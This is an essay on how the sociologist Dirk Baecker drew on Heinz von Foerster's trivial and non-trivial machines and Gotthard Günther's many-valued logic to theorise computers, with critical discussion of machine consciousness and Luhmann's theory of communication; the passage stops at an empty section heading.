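# Dirk Baecker and cybernetics: Heinz von Foerster, Gotthard Günther and machine intelligence

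## Heinz von Foerster: the observer and two kinds of machine

Dirk Baecker is a German sociologist in the tradition of Niklas Luhmann, whose theory treats society as a system of communications, not of people. Baecker taught at Witten/Herdecke University and at Zeppelin University until 2025, and since the 1990s he has written on computers and on what it might mean to call them intelligent. Much of his vocabulary for machines comes from Heinz von Foerster and Gotthard Günther, two cyberneticians who worked at the same American laboratory. Von Foerster divided machines into trivial and non-trivial ones, and Günther looked for a logic that allows more than one standpoint. Because Luhmann's definition of society already excludes people, Baecker cannot settle the standing of a computer by pointing out that it is not a person. He needs another way to describe what a computer does, which cybernetics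 provides.

Von Foerster (1911–2002) was a physicist from Vienna who moved to the United States in 1949 and found a job in an electron tube laboratory at the University of Illinois. In *Understanding Understanding*, a collection of his essays, von Foerster (2003) recalls that his paper on memory interested the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch, who brought him into a series of meetings in New York on feedback. The participants included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologist Margaret Mead. After a sabbatical in 1957, von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois, where Günther and the British neurophysiologist W. Ross Ashby joined him.

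### The observer

Cybernetics is the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. In a thermostat, the heater warms the room, a sensor registers the warmth, and the sensor's signal switches the heater off. Von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, put this loop, in which sensing governs acting, at the centre of the field. But the person who studies such loops also acts and senses. It takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory would also have to explain how somebody came to write it. Second-order cybernetics therefore studies observing systems, including the observer who does the studying.

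Von Foerster (1984) illustrates the observer's role in *Disorder/Order* with the sequence 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0. It looks random, and there seems to be no way to describe it except by listing every digit. But when the digits are spelled out in English, they are in alphabetical order, so a short description exists in English words but not in numerals. Von Foerster concluded that we invent order and disorder. That goes rather far, since people who choose English don't decide that "eight" comes before "five". It is hard to deny the more modest claim that how much order people find depends on the distinctions they bring.

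In this tradition, an observer is whatever draws a distinction and marks one side of it. A doctor who separates the ill from the healthy and attends to the ill is observing. An observer need not be a person, so a court that separates legal from illegal is also observing. The wording goes back to the mathematician George Spencer-Brown, whose command "Draw a distinction!" opens one of von Foerster's lectures.

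Von Foerster did not always use the word so widely. In the 1984 lecture he mocks journal editors who turn "I observed" into "It can be observed", because an "it" cannot be responsible and cannot observe. Yet in the same lecture he discusses Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper who sorts fast molecules from slow ones at a hole between two containers. He matches the demon's steps with those of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer: each reads, compares what it reads with an internal state, acts, changes the internal state and starts again. In sorting fast molecules from slow ones, the demon draws a distinction. Glanville (2003), in *Machines of Wonder and Elephants that Float through Air*, counts the demon among three machines that recur in von Foerster's work. These passages leave open whether a device that sorts is an observer or only somebody's tool for observing.

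A system is operationally closed when its operations connect only to its own earlier and later operations. It still interacts with the world, as a living thing does when it takes in food. The nervous system is an example of operational closure. A receptor in the skin or the eye signals how strongly something stimulates it but not what that something is, so the brain has to arrive at heat, light or sound through its own activity. Von Foerster estimated that we have 100 million sensory receptors and 10,000 billion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He inferred that we are 100,000 times more receptive to changes inside us than to changes outside.

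A pocket calculator can demonstrate the effect of closure. If someone enters any positive number and keeps pressing the square-root key, so that each output becomes the next input, the display settles at 1. Mathematicians call such a stable result a fixed point; von Foerster called it an "Eigen value", a term that has a different meaning in ordinary algebra. An onlooker can then predict the display but cannot tell which operation produces it, because repeated fourth or tenth roots also end at 1. In a lecture for Luhmann's birthday, printed in 1993, von Foerster proposed that communication is a stable pattern of this sort. When two people meet and shake hands or bow, each can count on the other's behavior without knowing the other's thoughts.

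### Two kinds of machine

By "machine" von Foerster means a rule, whether or not anyone has built it out of cogs. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. If x is the input and y the output, one function describes it completely:

y = f(x)

A machine that adds 2 turns 5 into 7 today, and it will do so again after a million years on a shelf. A non-trivial machine also has an internal state, z, which its own operations change. It takes two functions to describe:

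y = f(x, z)

z′ = g(x, z)

The first function gives the output, which depends on the input and the machine's current state. The second gives z′, the state the machine will be in when it receives its next input. Both functions are fixed, and nothing in the machine is random.

Here is a small one. It accepts two inputs, A and S, gives two outputs, 0 and 1, and has two states, I and II. In state I, A gives 0 and S gives 1. In state II it is the other way round. An A leaves the state alone and an S flips it. Start the machine in state I and feed it A, A, S, A, S, S, A:

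| Step | State before | Input | Output | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | A | 0 | I |
| 2 | I | A | 0 | I |
| 3 | I | S | 1 | II |
| 4 | II | A | 1 | II |
| 5 | II | S | 0 | I |
| 6 | I | S | 1 | II |
| 7 | II | A | 1 | II |

The input A gives 0 twice and then 1 twice. The input S gives 1, then 0, then 1. The machine follows a simple rule, giving 1 whenever the number of S's so far is odd. But someone who sees only the inputs and outputs, and expects a trivial machine, will think it is broken.

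Von Foerster's own example works in much the same way with four letters. Nizami (2020) quotes it in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*. Given the input "USA", the machine outputs 111 or 000, depending on its starting state. Von Foerster attributed the difference to different political persuasions. Nizami also notes that engineers already knew this design as a Mealy machine, after George Mealy, who described it in 1955.

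### How many machines there are

With two inputs and two outputs, the table of a trivial machine has two cells, each holding one of two outputs, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 trivial machines. If the machine has two internal states, its output table has four cells, one for each input in each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible output tables. The table for the next state also has four cells with two options each, so there are 16 possible state tables. Any output table can be paired with any state table, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 machines. For X inputs, Y outputs and Z states, the count is Y^(XZ) × Z^(XZ).

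The figure of 256 counts labelled tables, so it slightly overstates the variety of the machines' behaviour. Swapping the names of the two states usually gives a different pair of tables for a device that behaves the same from outside. In 64 of the 256, each input produces the same output in both states, so the machine behaves trivially however often its state changes.

The counts that von Foerster published are different. His formula of 1993 is n^(nz), where n is the number of symbols, the same for input and output, and z the number of states. This covers the output tables and leaves out the state tables, so for the small case it gives 16 and not 256. The number 256 does turn up in an essay of 1970, but there it counts the output tables of a machine with four states, next to 65,536 state tables. (Nizami gets 256 for the small machine, as above, and then 4,096 once it has a second two-valued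 input. The full count is 65,536.)

Von Foerster also argued that a machine cannot use more states than there are trivial tables, because any further state would repeat a table already in use. This looks like a mistake, because two states can give the same outputs but lead to different next states. A device with one button, whose lamp lights on every third press, needs three states, although one input and two outputs allow only two trivial tables. Even with this limit, by his count, four letters allow 256 trivial machines and 2²⁰⁴⁸ non-trivial ones, a number with more than 600 digits.

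### Can an outsider work the machine out?

Von Foerster used the big numbers to argue that someone who can only feed a non-trivial machine inputs and record its outputs cannot work out its rule, although whoever builds the machine determines everything about it. The English printing calls such machines "analytically determinable", evidently a slip for the opposite. He compared the problem to famous unsolvable problems in logic, but then openly settled for the weaker claim that finding the rule would take longer than the universe has existed.

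Von Foerster told a story about Ashby, who once built a box with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states, and told some graduate students to find out by morning how it worked. At six o'clock they were still there, "pale and green". Ashby then told them that there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. That figure does not fit the description, since four of each gives 4¹⁶ × 4¹⁶, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁹. Even if it were right, the number of possible machines would be a poor guide to the number of tests needed, as von Foerster's own example shows. There are 24 ways to scramble four letters, but finding out which one a trivial machine uses takes only four trials, because each trial rules out most of the remaining candidates.

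The American mathematician Edward Moore had studied this problem in 1956. In his setup, an experimenter may enter symbols and record the output, but may not open the box. Moore showed that a finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states, no two states behave alike, and the machine can get from any state to any other.

The conditions matter because if the machine has a state it can never leave, one unlucky input ends the investigation. Without a limit on the number of states, no amount of testing is enough, because the A-and-S machine might follow the same pattern for a million steps and then change. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* confirms that no algorithm deciphers every machine with an unknown number of states, but adds that a large proportion of them can be deciphered. Size also matters, since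 a lock that opens on one sequence of ten digits is a finite machine, yet a burglar may need billions of tries to open it.

So the claim is true for an observer who doesn't know the machine's size, and true in practice for many large machines, but false for a small machine of known size that meets Moore's conditions. This arguably suits von Foerster's philosophy better than his own slogan did. In 1984 he said that chance reflects our inability, not a feature of nature. On this view, unpredictability likewise depends on both the machine and what the observer knows about it.

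The Enigma, the cipher machine that the German military used in the Second World War, is a good test case. When the operator presses one of 26 keys, current runs through a set of wired rotors and lights one of 26 lamps. Each key press also turns a rotor by one twenty-sixth of a revolution, so the same key will usually light a different lamp next time. The Enigma is therefore a non-trivial machine, with the rotor positions as its internal state. Its output looked like noise to an eavesdropper, but a clerk with the right code book could turn it back into plain German. Polish and then British codebreakers also worked it out from the outside, with the help of leaked documents and good guesses about what the messages said.

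The Enigma does not resemble a person who says something unexpected. Its keys, lamps and rotor positions are fixed in advance, and it will never light up a Chinese character. Von Foerster liked to tell of the child who, when asked for 2 times 3, answers "green", or "that's how old I am". Those answers are outside the set that the question allows. An internal state explains why the same input can bring different outputs, but not how anyone comes by a new kind of output, so human spontaneity must be something else. Part of the difference, however, lies in how the observer listed the possible outputs, since a machine that prints letters could print "green" without leaving its alphabet. Von Foerster's two functions still have no place for the ability to revise that list, because the sets of inputs, outputs and states stay as they are.

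### Schoolchildren and computers

Von Foerster did not object to trivial machines themselves, since we want toasters to toast. When a car fails to start because the tank is empty, a change in its internal state has revealed its non-trivial side, and we call a mechanic to make it trivial again. He worried about institutions that do the same to people. In a lecture printed in 1972, he imagines a pupil who is asked when Napoleon was born. The answer "1769" is counted as right, but "Seven years before the Declaration of Independence" is counted as wrong, although it is the same year. He wrote that a test measures trivialisation, and that a perfect score means the pupil has become completely predictable. He called a question "illegitimate" if its answer is already known, and wished for schools that asked questions whose answers are not yet known.

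He made the same complaint about laboratories. His 1970 essay models an animal in a maze as a machine with eight states, four of which make it turn left and four right. A left turn brings a shock, which moves the animal to the next state, and a right turn brings food, which leaves its state unchanged. If the starting state is unknown, the chance of a right turn is one half on the first trial, five eighths on the second, and so on up to certainty. A psychologist would see a learning curve, though nothing in the model is random. The experimenter opens the animal up to look for its memory only at the end, when it always turns right and has therefore become a trivial machine.

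The distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines gave von Foerster little reason to think well of computers, since by his definition even the A-and-S machine is non-trivial, and nobody would call that intelligent. *Von Foerster meets Kohonen* (Honkela, 2005) does connect the distinction to artificial intelligence, through the self-organising map, a neural network that learns to arrange its inputs by similarity. Von Foerster objected to the words people used about computers. In *Thoughts and Notes on Cognition*, an essay from around 1970, he argues that a computer's "memory" is a store, which returns what was put into it, whereas someone who remembers breakfast says "scrambled eggs" and does not produce them. He also argues that a computer does not solve problems, because it has none, and that it helps us with ours as a hammer helps with nails. He likens the phrase "information storage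 and retrieval" to calling a garage a "transportation storage and retrieval system", because what is stored is documents, which inform only somebody who reads them.

Von Foerster thought the metaphors did harm once people forgot that they were metaphors. First, engineers gave machines the names of mental abilities. Then biologists looked in the brain for the counterparts of magnetic tapes and drums. In the Spanish-language collection *Las semillas de la cibernetica*, von Foerster (1991) calls this second move "mechanomorphisation" (translated), meaning that we know how the machine works because we built it, and so we suppose that we know how the mind works.

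The argument about memory works well against a tape drive, but less well against a machine that can use what it has taken in to say something different. Von Foerster did not rule out that computers might one day write their own memoirs, but he thought that some unsolved problems in the theory of knowledge had to be addressed before any question of hardware or software. He thanked Günther for help with the logic.

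## Gotthard Günther: a logic of several standpoints and reflection in machines

Gotthard Günther (1900–1984) came to cybernetics from philosophy. He took his doctorate in 1933 with a thesis on Hegel's logic and later emigrated to the United States, according to *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* (Vogd and Harth, 2023), which takes its title from one of Günther's books. In the 1950s he edited a science fiction series that included the first German translation of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. From 1961 to 1972 he was a research professor at von Foerster's laboratory.

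Von Foerster objected when engineers called a computer's store a "memory", but Günther took this usage as a sign that something had changed. In *Cognition and Volition*, he argues that anyone who talks of memory, intelligence and decisions in a machine connects the design of computers with abilities that a long tradition assigned to the psyche. Physics never had this problem, since nobody seriously asks whether electrons think. Günther concluded that cybernetics needed a logic that included subjects as well as things.

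### One place for the thinker

Classical logic has two values, true and false, and negation swaps one for the other. Philosophers have long divided the world in a similar way, into the object and the subject who thinks about it. Günther (2004) compares both pairs to left and right in *Cybernetic Ontology and Transjunctional Operations*, first published in 1962. Whoever uses such a logic has to decide which side it describes; as Günther wrote, "We cannot have it both ways". A theory that describes the object contains only objects and leaves out the thinker, while one that describes the subject, as in the philosophies of Fichte and Hegel, leaves out the independent thing.

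He illustrated this with a joke. A man asks a friend to pick up his wife at the steps of the Lincoln Memorial. The friend comes back alone and reports that he found only her body standing there. Günther thought the friend would be right in a strict language of objects.

The difficulty grows when there is a second thinker. Suppose Anna and Ben meet in a narrow corridor. Ben is an obstacle for Anna, so she steps to her left to get round him. But she is also an obstacle for Ben, who steps to his right, and they are face to face again. To get past, Anna has to treat Ben both as an obstacle and as someone for whom she is an obstacle.

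Vogd and Harth divide such a situation into three relations: I and It, Thou and It, and I and Thou. Anna faces the corridor, Ben faces the corridor, and they face each other. Vogd and Harth then argue that the Thou has two contradictory truth values, because it is both subject and object, and that two-valued logic cannot allow this. But Ben can be an object for Anna and a subject for himself without contradiction, just as a place can be north of the church and south of the station. This reply does not answer Günther's complaint of 1962 that two-valued logic alone cannot distinguish a person from a stone.

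### Contexture and polycontexturality

Günther gave each standpoint its own two-valued logic. From about 1970 he called the domain of each such logic a contexture. Von Goldammer (2019), in *Anmerkungen zur Polykontexturalitätstheorie*, defines a contexture as a domain in which all the rules of classical logic strictly hold.

*Negation and Contexture* uses everyday examples. A person is guilty or innocent in criminal law, healthy or ill in biology, and conservative or progressive in politics. None of these domains allows a third option. But it makes no sense to say that a sin has three corners or eight, because that pair of options belongs to a different domain. *Life as Polycontexturality*, an introduction to Günther's logic, explains that the rule of the excluded middle still holds inside a contexture, while further values make it possible to reject the contexture as a whole.

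In the corridor, Anna's contexture is the one in which she looks and Ben is part of what she sees. In Ben's contexture, the roles are reversed. A world that contains both contextures, with neither reducible to the other, is polycontextural. Anna can form a theory of what Ben is thinking, but the theory is one more object in her own contexture. Vogd and Harth quote a passage from 1975 in which Günther wrote that another person's inner life is as far out of reach as the regions where the heavenly hosts hover.

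Günther thought a lot depended on this. In *Life as Poly-Contexturality* (Günther, 2018), a reissue of an essay from the 1970s, he announced the end of a scientific epoch that had lasted almost 2,500 years. He called that epoch classical and the coming one trans-classical.

### Spreading systems instead of values

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had worked on logics with more than two values since 1920. According to Günther, he found a philosophical meaning for three values and for infinitely many, but not for any number in between. The extra values can lie on a scale between false and true, like the probabilities ¼, ½ and ¾. Günther granted that this use was legitimate and useful, but compared it to a man buying a Ferrari so that his wife can drive to the supermarket.

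Günther wanted to leave true and false as they were and distribute whole systems containing both values, whereas probability theory distributes the values within one system. His model was a thought experiment of von Foerster's from 1960. Someone puts cubes with magnetised faces into a box and shakes it, and after a while the cubes have joined into an orderly structure. Günther treated each cube as a small two-valued system, with its north pole either outside or inside. The shaking rearranges the cubes but changes nothing within them.

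In his formalism, any two values form a two-valued system. With m values there are

m(m − 1)/2

such systems, because each value pairs with m − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Two values give one system, which is classical logic. Three values give three systems (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3), as many as the relations between Anna, Ben and the corridor. Four values give six.

The new operation that this makes possible is the transjunction. Imagine two judges who each vote 1 for guilty or 2 for not guilty. The table shows three ways to combine their votes:

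| First judge | Second judge | And | Or | Transjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under "and", the court convicts only if both judges vote guilty, while under "or" one guilty vote is enough. The transjunction keeps the verdict when the judges agree. When they disagree, it rejects the choice between guilty and not guilty, for example by sending the case to a family court. The value 3 stands for this rejection, not for "perhaps guilty", since a judge can refer a custody dispute to another court without half believing that somebody has committed a crime.

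Which value marks rejection depends on the pair. For the pair 1 and 2 it is 3, and for the pair 2 and 3 it is 1. So every value belongs to some systems and lies outside others. There are other transjunctions, such as one that rejects the choice in only one of the two cases of disagreement.

### Patterns without values

The "and" column reads 1, 2, 2, 2. If only sameness and difference matter, we can write it as abbb: one sign, then a different sign three times. The "or" column becomes aaab. Swapping 1 and 2 throughout the "and" column gives 2, 1, 1, 1, which is still abbb. Two values can fill the four places in 16 ways, and since each way shares its pattern with its mirror image, there are eight patterns. With up to four different signs, there are fifteen:

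| Different signs | Patterns | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aaaa | 1 |
| 2 | aaab, aaba, abaa, abbb, aabb, abab, abba | 7 |
| 3 | aabc, abac, abca, abbc, abcb, abcc | 6 |
| 4 | abcd | 1 |

Of the fifteen patterns possible in a four-line table, classical two-valued logic can use only the eight in the first two rows. The other seven need at least one value from outside the original pair, so each involves a rejection. One of them is abbc, the transjunction in the judges' table. Günther took these seven as the operations that a logic of several standpoints would need.

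These patterns are the starting point of kenogrammatics (from the Greek *kenos*, "empty"), a theory of forms that do not yet have values. Baecker later took up the idea in a "kenogrammar" of his own. Von Goldammer describes a kenogram as a single empty sign and a morphogram as a sequence of them. Günther's followers also use coarser counts. If only how often each sign occurs matters, and not the order, the fifteen patterns shrink to five. If only the number of different signs matters, there are four.

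Von Goldammer considers it an advantage that patterns are free of contradictions, which always arise between values. But patterns are free of contradictions because they contain no assertions. Somebody still has to put values back in before a pattern can be about guilt, corridors or machines.

### The consciousness of machines

Günther had already asked what all this means for machines in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines", 1957). He distinguished classical machines, such as cranes, which do physical work, from trans-classical machines, which take over part of what had counted as reflection. In another text, quoted by von Goldammer (2016) in *Number and Logos*, Günther writes that the classical mechanism copies laws of thought that deal only with things, whereas the trans-classical one is meant to repeat the basic laws of an existence that includes subjectivity.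 Luhmann later borrowed the term "trans-classical" for computers, which Hippe (2024), in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, considers justified if the computers learn and adapt to context.

For Günther, reflection has several layers. In a passage that Vogd and Harth quote from the 1957 book, he follows Hegel and lists three parts of a full theoretical consciousness. It has an object, it knows itself in contrast to the object, and it knows about the tension between the two. Anna sees the wall, knows that she is not the wall, and can notice that she is the one making this distinction.

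Günther set no limit on which mental processes could pass to a machine. Any process that people had thought purely subjective might turn out to be a mechanism that someone can describe from outside, and Vogd and Harth add that an engineer can then build it. The discovery still presupposes that somebody had misinterpreted the process as subjective. I may learn that the chair I saw was an illusion or a dream, but Günther argued that no evidence could persuade me that nobody was there to have the experience.

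So each time a machine takes over an ability, such as playing chess or translating a letter, people learn that this ability was not what made them subjects. Vogd and Harth compare this with a meditation exercise: whatever you can observe, whether your body, your feelings or your thoughts, cannot be the one who observes. On this argument, no advance in engineering can do away with the subject, but each one leaves Günther less to say about it, until he can say only that the subject does the interpreting.

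He also thought that some reflection takes place in neither the I nor the Thou and appears only in the It, an object. People can never fully understand their own thought by thinking about it, so they have to deal with the rest by acting on the outside world. On this reading, people build thinking machines partly to see something in themselves that introspection doesn't reach.

As with von Foerster's non-trivial machine, what the observer knows matters here. An outside observer might in theory specify a human body completely, but the person living in it never has that knowledge and has to decide and act without it. Günther located the difference between I and Thou in this gap in knowledge, which gave the distinction what he called a technical counterpart.

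Günther's 1962 essay is more guarded than the title of the 1957 book. He writes that engineers might one day reproduce all the behaviour of self-reflective beings. Even then, he says, it would be "arrant nonsense" to call the computer conscious, because machine and human consciousness would be only "phenomenally identical", alike in everything that can be observed. His reason is that human consciousness arose over billions of years without anyone planning it, while self-aware engineers would build the machine quickly and from other materials. But a different origin doesn't prove a different result, since a diamond made in a laboratory is still a diamond.

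### What the extra values add

An ordinary computer can run all of this logic. A program for a transjunction on all three values returns p if p and q are equal, and 6 − p − q otherwise. For 1 and 2 it returns 3, for 1 and 3 it returns 2, and for 2 and 3 it returns 1. Each value fits in two bits. The statement "the value of p is 3" is itself either true or false, so a logician can describe the whole system in two-valued terms. It is therefore unclear what the additional values achieve.

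Some of Günther's defenders deny that the translation works. Von Goldammer argues that every existing computer, however many processors it has, is a single contexture, because one Turing machine could carry out all its steps in sequence. He counts learning and perception among the truly polycontextural processes, which he says could never run in sequence. The smallest such process would link three contextures and would no longer be a Turing machine.

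The evidence for this is weak. In 2016 von Goldammer also wrote that a computer cannot change its behaviour by learning, since it would have to rewrite the program that controls it. But a program can rewrite its own code, because code and data share one memory, and neural networks change their behaviour in training. He also called translation in context an unsolved problem, but by 2023 Vogd and Harth were listing translation among the things that machines do. Von Goldammer concedes that all observing and measuring is sequential, in which case nobody could observe the difference between a polycontextural machine and an ordinary one.

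A more modest defence, without the claim about computing, is that the extra values keep track of how standpoints are distributed. Whoever writes the little program above sees p and q at once, but neither Anna nor Ben can do so in the corridor. A two-valued description of Anna and Ben is written from its author's standpoint but leaves that standpoint out. Jansen (2014), in *Zweiwertigkeit und Mehrwertigkeit*, raises a related problem in Luhmann's theory, where social systems observe one another but remain caught within themselves. He proposes to interpret the problem using Günther's work, since two-valued logic can accommodate only one instance of reflection.

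This argument is better, but it has its own weakness. Günther's tables also put every standpoint on one sheet of paper, where a single reader can survey them. Vogd and Harth notice this about their own diagrams, which wrongly suggest that a super-consciousness could occupy all the positions at once. There are also more conventional ways to keep standpoints apart, such as epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, which attaches each statement to a knower and usually uses only the values true and false.

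Falk and Eichler (2022) apply Günther's formalism to two well-known examples from physics in which different observers work with logics that are valid only locally. They argue that once physicists become aware of such limits, they design mathematical transformations, which then become part of the theory. But those transformations are ordinary mathematics, and physicists found them without Günther's formalism.

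Günther's logic requires its users to state whose distinction they are using and gives them a sign for rejecting it. This is useful to a sociologist comparing the standpoint of a court with that of a hospital, but it is much less than the new kind of computer that von Goldammer hopes for. Baecker later judged that nobody had ever used Günther's programme.

### Vogd and Harth on current AI

Vogd and Harth, sociologists at Witten/Herdecke, try to apply Günther's logic to the AI of 2023. They first argue that more data will not make AI objective, because a system has to ignore most of its input to recognise anything, and different systems ignore different things. They mention an image classifier that learned to identify horses by the photo credits rather than the animals. They call this dependence on a standpoint a "subjective component" (translated), and add that they don't mean an intention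 or felt experience.

They also gave GPT-3 a passage they had written about how a model that imitates an author exposes the routine in the author's writing. GPT-3 continued in the first person, and after some paragraphs the "I" was a calculating machine without a will. The result supports their point about routine, but it is not evidence of how GPT-3 sees itself, because the passage had already supplied the idea.

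They are similarly cautious about LaMDA, a Google chatbot that told the engineer Blake Lemoine it was afraid of being switched off. Lemoine concluded that it was conscious and said so publicly, and Google dismissed him. Vogd and Harth think that people who have such a conversation can hardly avoid seeing the machine as conscious, at least for a moment. But they point out that even among humans, talk about an inner life depends on a shared language, which a machine can also learn.

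Vogd and Harth use Günther's logic when they ask what it would take for a machine to be a subject. They start from free will. The physicist Max Planck held that the will is determined when seen from outside and free when seen from inside, and that the puzzle arises only when people confuse the two standpoints. Vogd and Harth assign each view to its own logical place. They argue that we feel free because we cannot know all the causes acting in us and have to decide anyway. A machine that had to carry on without knowing everything could be in the same position, and they see no objection in principle to building one.

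Carrying on without knowing everything is too easy a test for being a subject, because a thermostat passes it, and so does the two-state machine with the inputs A and S. The question was whether a machine could have an inside for which the gap in its knowledge would be a problem, and neither of these machines has one.

Their other, stricter condition is that they would be prepared to speak of consciousness if transjunctions allowed a system to reflect on its own distinctions, and with them its own standpoint. Current language models do something like this in their answers. A model will reject the question if asked whether a sin has three corners or eight, and explain what is wrong with it. In Günther's terms of 1962, its behaviour on this point is phenomenally identical to a person's, and he thought cybernetics could establish nothing more.

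## 1988 to 2018: Baecker brings cybernetics into the sociology of computers

Luhmann had used cybernetics long before Baecker wrote about computers. Paetau, in *Niklas Luhmann and Cybernetics*, names Wiener, Ashby and von Foerster among those who influenced him deeply, though Luhmann never called his own approach cybernetic and adapted its principles to his theory in a rather idiosyncratic way. Baecker went back to the cyberneticians' own texts, at first as an editor and translator. The earliest such work in his list of publications, *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2023), is *Objekte* (1988), a book by the British cybernetician Ranulph Glanville. In 1993 Baecker wrote the introduction, "Kybernetik zweiter Ordnung" ("Second-Order Cybernetics"), to *Wissen und Gewissen*, a German collection of von Foerster's essays.

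He then turned to intelligence, which he treated as distributed in a system. He presented "The Intelligence of Ignorance in Self-Referential Systems" at a cybernetics congress in Vienna in 1994, and in 1995 he contributed "Über Verteilung und Funktion der Intelligenz im System" ("On the Distribution and Function of Intelligence in the System") to a volume on sociology and artificial intelligence. In "Nichttriviale Transformation", also from 1995, he took von Foerster's word "non-trivial", which had described devices, and applied it to societies.

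The word loses some of its meaning when applied to society. Nobody can list the states of a society as von Foerster listed those of his machines, and a sociologist who publishes a forecast of a bank run may help to cause one. Von Foerster's counts and Moore's conditions for identifying a machine therefore no longer apply. Only the warning that the same measure may have a different effect the second time still holds.

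In *The Joker in the Box or The Theory Form of the System*, Baecker (2002) argues that systems theory replaces causal explanation with functional explanation. A causal explanation of library fines identifies the decision that introduced them, while a functional one starts from the problem of getting books back and compares fines with other solutions, such as a deposit. Non-triviality is one of his models for this general method, along with self-organisation and dance. He ends with a concept of communication that includes passing on knowledge but is "above all the tracing of ignorance".

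Baecker treats ignorance, which was a nuisance for von Foerster's experimenter, as a reason to communicate. People talk because there is something they don't know, or because they want to keep someone else from knowing something, as when a seller conceals the lowest price he would accept. *The dark side of knowledge*, which draws on Baecker's writings about management, adds that knowledge is itself a selection of which differences count, and that a different selection was possible.

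### Luhmann's open question

In Luhmann's theory, a communication combines information, utterance and understanding. Suppose Anna says that it is cold in the room. The information is the temperature, and the utterance is her saying so, perhaps because she would like Ben to shut the window. To understand her, Ben has to tell the two apart, and his reply shows whether he does. He may look at the thermometer, or he may ask why she doesn't shut the window herself. The thermometer gives the same information, but nobody looks for a motive behind its reading.

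Communication is operationally closed because only communications lead to further communications. Anna's thoughts are not part of it, but communication would stop without minds to address. Luhmann called this relation structural coupling, in which two closed systems depend on each other but neither can carry out the other's operations.

Luhmann noticed that whoever enters data into a computer does not know what somebody else will get out of it, even though the computer looks like a trivial machine, which computes a definite output from a definite input (Harth and Lorenz, 2017, *„Hello World“*). Baecker (2007), in *Communication with Computers*, concludes that the computer separates utterance from understanding. If teachers type in marks and a parent later reads a forecast of exam results on a screen, the parent can understand the forecast, but no teacher has uttered it and nobody's intention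 would explain it.

Luhmann therefore called the computer the only alternative in sight to the coupling between communication and consciousness. In a passage from 1997 that Hippe quotes, he asked what would follow if computers constructed a reality of their own and coupled it with minds and with communication. He didn't answer this, but wrote that every theory of society should reserve an "indeterminate place" (translated) for it. He set aside whether computers work like minds and whether their internal operations are communications.

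Hippe tries to fill that place with the trans-classical machine, a term Luhmann had borrowed from Günther. Hippe applies the term only to computers that learn and adapt, so it excludes a payroll program, however complicated. In Hippe's account, formal writing such as program code couples these systems to communication, just as ordinary language couples minds to communication.

Hippe also corrects Luhmann's view that computers operate without meaning. For Luhmann, meaning arises when a system selects one possibility while others remain in the background. Hippe argues that adaptive systems can make "proto-contingent" selections within a limited range of choices. A selection is contingent if it could have turned out differently. For example, a spam filter can shift the line between junk and ordinary mail as it learns, but it cannot start sorting messages by how funny they are. Von Goldammer,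 who treats every existing computer as a single contexture, would presumably not call such a filter trans-classical. An advantage of Hippe's criterion is that an engineer can check whether a system meets it.

### Who has to understand?

Harth and Lorenz reviewed how systems theorists had dealt with the question since 1991. That year, the sociologist Peter Fuchs proposed that computers take part in communication if they can distinguish utterance from information, as minds do. He firmly denied that computers of the time could do this, so a conversation between a person and a computer involved consciousness on only one side.

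Elena Esposito, another sociologist in Luhmann's tradition, argued in 2001 that computers can disturb communication productively without being minds. But she also held that "sooner or later somebody has to understand what the computer says" (translated). She observed that people who talk to a computer know, on reflection, that it is a machine, and don't try to avoid boring it.

Baecker first took up the question at length in "Niklas Luhmann in the Society of the Computer", which appeared in German in 2001 and in English in 2006. He wrote that no phenomenon tests Luhmann's sociology harder. A computer processes data according to its own programs, so the output does not show how it did so or who entered the data. Baecker foresaw an emergency for the theory, in which sociologists would observe communication that Luhmann's concept of communication could no longer describe.

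### The next society

Baecker's answer was to place the computer in a history of media. In *Studien zur nächsten Gesellschaft* (2007), he takes the term "next society" from the management writer Peter Drucker and applies it to the society that forms around the computer, as modern society formed around print. He takes from Luhmann the idea that a new medium makes more communication possible than a society can handle, so the society has to find a way to select from the surplus or confine the medium to its margins.

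Print is his clearest case. Once printers had multiplied newspapers, court judgments and banknotes, readers could lay them side by side and draw conclusions that no author had thought of. This produced a surplus of criticism. Modern society dealt with it by letting markets, publics and scientific truths settle into restless balances, which Baecker calls equilibrium. The whole scheme, as he set it out in 2011, looks like this:

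| Medium | Society | Surplus | Structure | Form of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Tribal | References to absent things | Tribes | Boundaries |
| Writing | Ancient | Symbols | Social strata | Purpose (*telos*) |
| Print | Modern | Criticism | Functional subsystems, such as law and science | Equilibrium |
| Computer | Next | Control | Networks | Possibly "system" |

Older media and forms do not disappear, so people still talk, print and ask what something is for. In *Die Beratung der Gesellschaft*, Baecker explains this continuity by calling society a one-time invention, a term he takes from biology. Society's basic principle stays the same, while its surface changes with each epoch.

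The word "control" comes from Ashby. Nobody can fully understand a complex partner, but one can adjust one's own part in the interaction and remember what worked. The graduate students in von Foerster's story about Ashby's box might have learned to use the box without finding out its rule. Baecker expects computers to become better at this kind of control than people.

He also makes the computer a model for the next society as a whole. The computer has a memory and refers back to its own operations, and nobody can see how it works. Baecker expects families, companies and universities to organise themselves similarly, each looking for its next step under uncertainty. This is close to a society of non-trivial machines, although here the machines also take one another as inputs.

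Baecker lists several objections to the scheme himself. Photography, the telephone and television may have mattered as much as the four media he chose, and a society may not have only one structure. His dates are also very rough, with the supposed introduction of language placed four million years ago, long before *Homo sapiens*. He replies that the scheme separates phenomena sharply enough to be worth trying out. That is a fair defence of the scheme as a sketch, but it doesn't justify using it to forecast.

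### Conditions for taking part

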